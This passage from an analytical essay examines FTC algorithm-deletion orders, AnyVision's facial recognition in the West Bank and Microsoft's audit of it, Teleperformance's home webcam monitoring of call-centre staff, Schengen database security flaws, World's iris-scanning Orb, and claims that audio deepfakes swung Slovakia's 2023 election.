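Lawyers call the order to destroy models algorithm deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement. During training, the software adjusts its internal numbers as it processes each photo. Those numbers hold what it has learned, so the software works just as well if the company later deletes the photos. An order that covers only the data therefore lets the company keep most of what it gained. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, argued that companies shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they develop with it, according to Mintz (2024).

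The FTC hadn't always taken this view. Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption* quotes another commissioner, Rohit Chopra, who called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data. However, Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* identifies at least one precedent, the case of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

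Algorithm deletion can be a heavy penalty because, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out, complex models can take years and millions of dollars to develop. They add that the FTC can often get more through a settlement than a court would order, so it's uncertain how the remedy would fare if a company fought it in court. Deletion also doesn't put a company back where it started. Everalbum could still train new models on public images or with its customers' consent, and its engineers still knew how to build them.

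The FTC has since become more cautious about regulating AI. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, saying the case unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). The same reasoning could easily apply to an order to delete a model, though the Rytr case wasn't about deletion.

A closer parallel to Ever is the case of OkCupid, over which the FTC announced a settlement on 30 March 2026. The FTC alleged that the dating service had given nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data, to Clarifai, an AI company that makes facial recognition software. OkCupid had promised otherwise in its privacy policy. ComplexDiscovery reported that the settlement carried no fine but imposed a 20-year order with a permanent ban on misrepresenting data practices. The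 FTC settled with OkCupid's operator and its affiliate Match Group Americas, not with Clarifai.

On the same day, Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, told a conference that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He said that all options were still available but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. When a company has built a model from photos it had no right to use, deleting the model comes closer to solving the problem than a promise to describe data practices accurately.

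## Surveillance, biometric identity and election deepfakes

In October 2019 Solon reported for NBC News that Israeli security forces were using facial recognition software from AnyVision, an Israeli start-up that Microsoft had invested in, to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. AnyVision denied it, and lawyers Microsoft hired to investigate found no evidence of the mass surveillance programme described in the press.

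### AnyVision in the West Bank

AnyVision openly supplied software for the Israeli army's checkpoints. WLRN's *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*, an NPR report from that summer, describes how Palestinians entering Israel put an electronic ID card on a sensor and looked into a camera, and the software compared their faces with photos the army had taken when they applied for permits. About 450,000 of the West Bank's 2.7 million Palestinians had photos in the database. Many labourers liked the new gates, and one construction worker said he used to spend two hours in the crowd. But labourers had to be scanned to work in Israel, while Israelis drove through separate checkpoints without a scan.

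Checkpoints used facial recognition to confirm people's identities, and Israeli forces allegedly also used it to find people. In July 2019, the Israeli business newspaper TheMarker reported that AnyVision's technology was part of a "much more confidential" programme to track "potential Palestinian assailants". According to *Israeli Face-recognition Startup Used in East Jerusalem, NBC Investigation Finds*, a Haaretz article reposted by AURDIP, Solon had five sources for the system's use, and its purpose was to identify people wanted for interrogation.

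According to Biometric Update's *AnyVision exec responds to facial recognition controversy*, one source told NBC that the project's nickname was "Google Ayosh", a reference to the ability to search for people in the occupied territories. NBC also reported that police used AnyVision's software in East Jerusalem.

In response, AnyVision's chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, threatened to sue NBC, denied that the West Bank was occupied and suggested that Palestinian activists were funding the reporter. He later apologised and declined to comment. Max Constant, the chief commercial officer, denied that anyone was using the software for surveillance in the West Bank or Gaza, or that Israeli police were using it to track suspects in East Jerusalem. He compared the checkpoints to the fast lanes for registered travellers at American airports.

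Constant added that AnyVision had no access to the data its customers' systems produced. That is better for privacy, but it also means the company may not have known whom its customers were looking for. The denial still has some credibility, because the company would have known what it had sold and to whom. Etshtein had also told TheMarker that he didn't sell to Russia, but Biometric Update's *Oosto bought for 125m* refers to the later discovery of AnyVision deals in Russia and Hong Kong. Unless those deals came after his interview, his assurances weren't reliable.

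### Microsoft's principles and the Holder audit

Microsoft's venture fund, M12, was one of several investors that put a total of $74 million into AnyVision in June 2019. Six months earlier, Microsoft (2018) had published principles for its own facial recognition work, including a promise not to deploy the technology in surveillance that it believed would put democratic freedoms at risk. Another principle, on notice and consent, covered only private-sector customers, so it wouldn't have applied to an army checkpoint.

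Microsoft asked AnyVision to sign a pledge on facial recognition before the deal closed, according to Weiss (2020) in *Microsoft Divests from AnyVision After Audit into Alleged Mass Surveillance Program*. But M12 told NPR that summer that it was still discussing with AnyVision how to verify compliance, so Microsoft had invested before this was settled.

After the press reports, Microsoft hired former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to audit AnyVision. According to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank*, the lawyers interviewed employees and outsiders, reviewed company records and technical specifications, watched product demonstrations and visited AnyVision's facilities. They confirmed that the checkpoints used AnyVision's software.

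In March 2020, M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) reported the main finding, that the "available evidence demonstrated" that AnyVision's technology did not power a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank and never had. The lawyers therefore "could not substantiate a breach" of the pledge.

The audit is real evidence against part of Solon's story, but it leaves several questions open. Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy* reported Covington's acknowledgment that "legal restrictions on the disclosure of sensitive information" had limited its review in some respects. Such restrictions would cover a secret military project, so although the lawyers could examine AnyVision closely, they probably saw much less of what its customer was doing.

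The finding also doesn't establish whether the army was tracking people with someone else's software. Another Israeli company, TSG, had said it added facial recognition to a system that used footage from West Bank roads. In 2021 the Washington Post described a military facial recognition programme in the West Bank. The story, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), quoted a woman who called the system in Hebron a "total violation of privacy of an entire people". The army told the Post that its "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism. Amnesty International's *Israel using previously unreported facial recognition system* later described Red Wolf, which scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints in Hebron and adds them to databases without their consent.

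Solon's sources may have been right about the tracking but wrong about the supplier. That would mean five people made the same mistake, which is unlikely but possible, since TheMarker had already named AnyVision.

The alleged tracking targeted people wanted for interrogation, but to find them the software would have to scan everyone who passed the camera. The finding that AnyVision did not power a "mass surveillance program" doesn't rule out smaller searches. Because the finding is about the West Bank, it also doesn't settle the dispute between NBC and AnyVision over policing in East Jerusalem.

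Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition. It said a minority investor has less control over a product than Microsoft has over its own technology. Lazaroff reports in *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition firm AnyVision* that campaigners who had gathered 75,000 signatures against the investment claimed a victory.

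Microsoft's explanation is reasonable, but it had a similar problem with technology it owned. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft disabled some of the military's services the following month, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025). The parking company Metropolis bought AnyVision, by then called Oosto, in January 2025 for $125 million, far less than the $352 million AnyVision had raised from investors.

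### Cameras in workers' homes

In August 2021 NBC News published Solon's report on Teleperformance, a call centre company whose clients included Apple, Amazon and Uber. Many of its employees had started working from home, and in March it had begun issuing a new contract in Colombia. According to the International Business Times, the company sent the eight-page contract to 95% of its 39,000 workers there.

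The contract allowed Teleperformance to put cameras in workers' homes, pointed at their desks, and record them in real time. AI software could analyse the video for forbidden objects such as phones and paper. Workers also had to agree to voice analysis, to give fingerprints and photos, and to take a polygraph test if asked. Another clause covered data and images of any children the monitoring tools picked up.

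*Contact Centre Agents to be Monitored Via Webcam* (Read, 2021) had described a similar Teleperformance system that March. Its software scanned at random during a shift for workers who were eating, looking at their phones or away from their desks, and sent a photo of any breach to a manager. Workers who needed to leave their desks had to click "break mode" and give a reason. It could also mark people as idle if they hadn't touched the mouse or keyboard for a while, which has more to do with productivity than security.

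Teleperformance told NBC that the contract obtained consent for a range of situations so that the company could comply with privacy law while developing tools for working from home, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Call Center Worker Complaints About Plans to Monitor Them* (2021). It also pointed to a "Great Place to Work" certificate based on confidential employee surveys. In a later lawsuit over working conditions, shareholders listed such certificates among the company statements they called false or misleading, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023).

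Apple said it banned its suppliers from using video monitoring and that Teleperformance didn't use it on teams working for Apple. Amazon said it hadn't asked for extra monitoring. Uber said it had asked for it, because call centre staff can see customers' card details and trips, and it wanted to know that nobody else was looking at this information or copying it onto a phone.

Uber's concern was legitimate, because software can stop a worker from downloading a customer's card number but not from photographing the screen. That is a fair argument for some sort of camera during Uber shifts, at least if the worker has a separate room to work in. It doesn't explain the polygraph, the clause about children, or why people working for Apple had to sign.

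One of those people, in Bogotá, told NBC that she worked in her bedroom and didn't want a camera there. She signed because she was afraid of losing her job. 9to5Mac reported that her supervisor had told her she would be moved off the Apple account if she refused.

Her signature shows that she preferred the contract to the risk of losing her job, which is weak evidence that she accepted the camera. Office workers usually can't refuse to have a manager in the room either, but the manager doesn't follow them home. Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to, which is difficult when the company is still developing the tools. And the worker was signing for other people in her home, much as Ever's customers had vouched for everyone in their photos.

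Teleperformance workers in Albania complained to the country's data protection commissioner at the end of 2020, and the commissioner ruled that the company couldn't use webcams to monitor them at home. When an employer has so much more power than its workers, a ban like this protects them better than a consent form, because nobody has to risk their job by refusing to sign.

A union can do something similar by bargaining for all workers together. In December 2022, Teleperformance signed an agreement with the union federation UNI Global to improve labour rights for its 440,000 staff, and it has signed another covering its 40,000 workers in Colombia. Both agreements came too late to help workers who had to decide individually whether to sign in 2021.

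### Europe's border database

In July 2025, Bloomberg and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports revealed security problems in the second version of the Schengen Information System (SIS II). European border authorities use this database to share alerts about suspected criminals and people they consider to be in the EU illegally.

The reporters had obtained emails and a confidential 2024 audit by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. The auditors found thousands of cybersecurity problems that they rated as "high" severity. According to Statewatch's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025), which quotes the Bloomberg story, they also found that an "excessive number" of accounts had administrator-level access, which "internal attackers" could exploit. Administrators can usually change records, so an attacker with this access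 could alter data as well as leak it.

The documents suggested that Sopra Steria, the contractor that developed and maintains the system, took between eight months and five and a half years to fix problems after the EU agency eu-LISA reported them, according to Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities*.

The European Commission replied on the day of publication that there was no evidence that anyone had obtained or stolen data, according to Agence Europe's *Security flaws in Schengen Information System* (2025). This agreed with Bloomberg's own report. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out theft, because an insider with administrator access doesn't have to break in and may leave few traces.

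Europe has since relied more on the database. SIS II has a role in the Entry/Exit System, a biometric system for the EU's external borders that was due to start in October 2025. Three months after the launch, EU home affairs commissioner Magnus Brunner said the new border system had detected about 300 passengers who posed security threats, according to BTA's *EU Border System Flagged 300 Passengers as Security Threats*.

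Statewatch's *EU states failing to uphold immigration data safeguards* reports that the database holds more than 321,000 alerts about people facing deportation orders. Under a proposed EU law, governments would use information from the database in fast-track deportation decisions. The Commission's assurance about theft doesn't establish whether Sopra Steria has fixed the flaws. For someone facing deportation, an altered record could matter more than a stolen one.

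### The Orb moves into offices

The month before the border story, Solon covered the British launch of Sam Altman's Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are human and haven't signed up before. It then issues a World ID, a digital credential the person can use elsewhere as proof.

On 18 October 2026 the project, called World, made World ID for Zoom generally available to Zoom's business customers, so that people on video calls can use the credential to prove they aren't deepfakes. World is also offering to put Orbs in clients' offices to sign up their staff, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026).

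Telling people from machines is a real problem, and OpenAI, which Altman also runs, is one of the companies whose technology makes it harder. But proving that someone is human doesn't prove who they are, since a fraudster using a deepfake to impersonate a colleague on video is also human. A service like this also has to match the face on the call to the person who enrolled.

World's list of early partners, which includes the investment firms Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, is weak evidence of demand. Bain's crypto arm and Pantera have both bought World's cryptocurrency, WLD, so they stand to gain if the project succeeds.

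An employee whose company has put an Orb in the office may find it harder to refuse a scan than someone who walks up to one out of curiosity, especially if important meetings come to require a World ID. If employers make the scan compulsory, they will face the same objection Teleperformance faced over monitoring workers in their bedrooms.

### The fake voices in Slovakia

On 29 September 2023, the day before Slovakia's parliamentary election, Bloomberg reported that videos with AI deepfakes of politicians' voices were spreading on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram. The findings came from Reset, a research group that studies how technology affects democracy. Rolf Fredheim, who did the research, had previously tracked disinformation at NATO's StratCom.

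In the best-known clip, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to spend two minutes discussing with a journalist how to buy votes from the Roma minority. Experts consulted by the news agency AFP concluded that the audio came from an AI tool trained on recordings of the two speakers. The far-right party Republika had also posted advertisements that used AI imitations of the voices of Šimečka and the president, Zuzana Čaputová, to warn against following "the progressive herd blindly".

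Fredheim told Bloomberg there was "every reason to think" professional manipulators were looking at such tools. The warning was sensible but didn't identify who had made the Šimečka clip. Bloomberg's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) didn't claim the clips would decide the election.

Other outlets went further after Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, beat Šimečka. The Times asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes". The idea was plausible because the clip had appeared two days before the vote, during a legal silence period when Slovak media couldn't discuss election news, and Šimečka had led in the exit polls.

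In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that this explanation is much too simple. They suggest that the exit polls were wrong partly because Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to answer.

A more basic problem with the exit poll evidence is that exit pollsters question people who have already voted. If the clip had changed many votes, the change should have shown up in those polls too, so a gap between the polls and the count points to a polling error. Fico's win also wasn't a great surprise, since Bloomberg had named his party as one of the frontrunners before the vote.

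The commentary also describes conditions that had favoured Fico for years. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, and many Slovaks felt a historical attachment to Russia. The previous government had collapsed in December 2022 after much infighting. Before the election only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

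These conditions explain how Fico could win without a deepfake, but they don't prove that the clip had no effect. People who already expected cheating may have been more willing to believe a recording of it, and De Nadal and Jančárik themselves write that it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake". To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many people heard the clip, believed it and changed their vote or stayed at home because of it. Much of the sharing seems to have happened on Telegram, where it is harder to track. The claim that a deepfake swung the election is unproven, and the evidence usually offered for it is poor.

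Fico didn't comment on the clip, but other prominent politicians shared it with their large audiences. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Bloomberg that its fact checkers were debunking false claims about the election but that it exempted posts from political parties because it didn't want to stop politicians' speech from reaching the public. That policy is reasonable for a politician's own opinions but makes much less sense for Republika's advertisements, which put the party's message in its opponents' voices.
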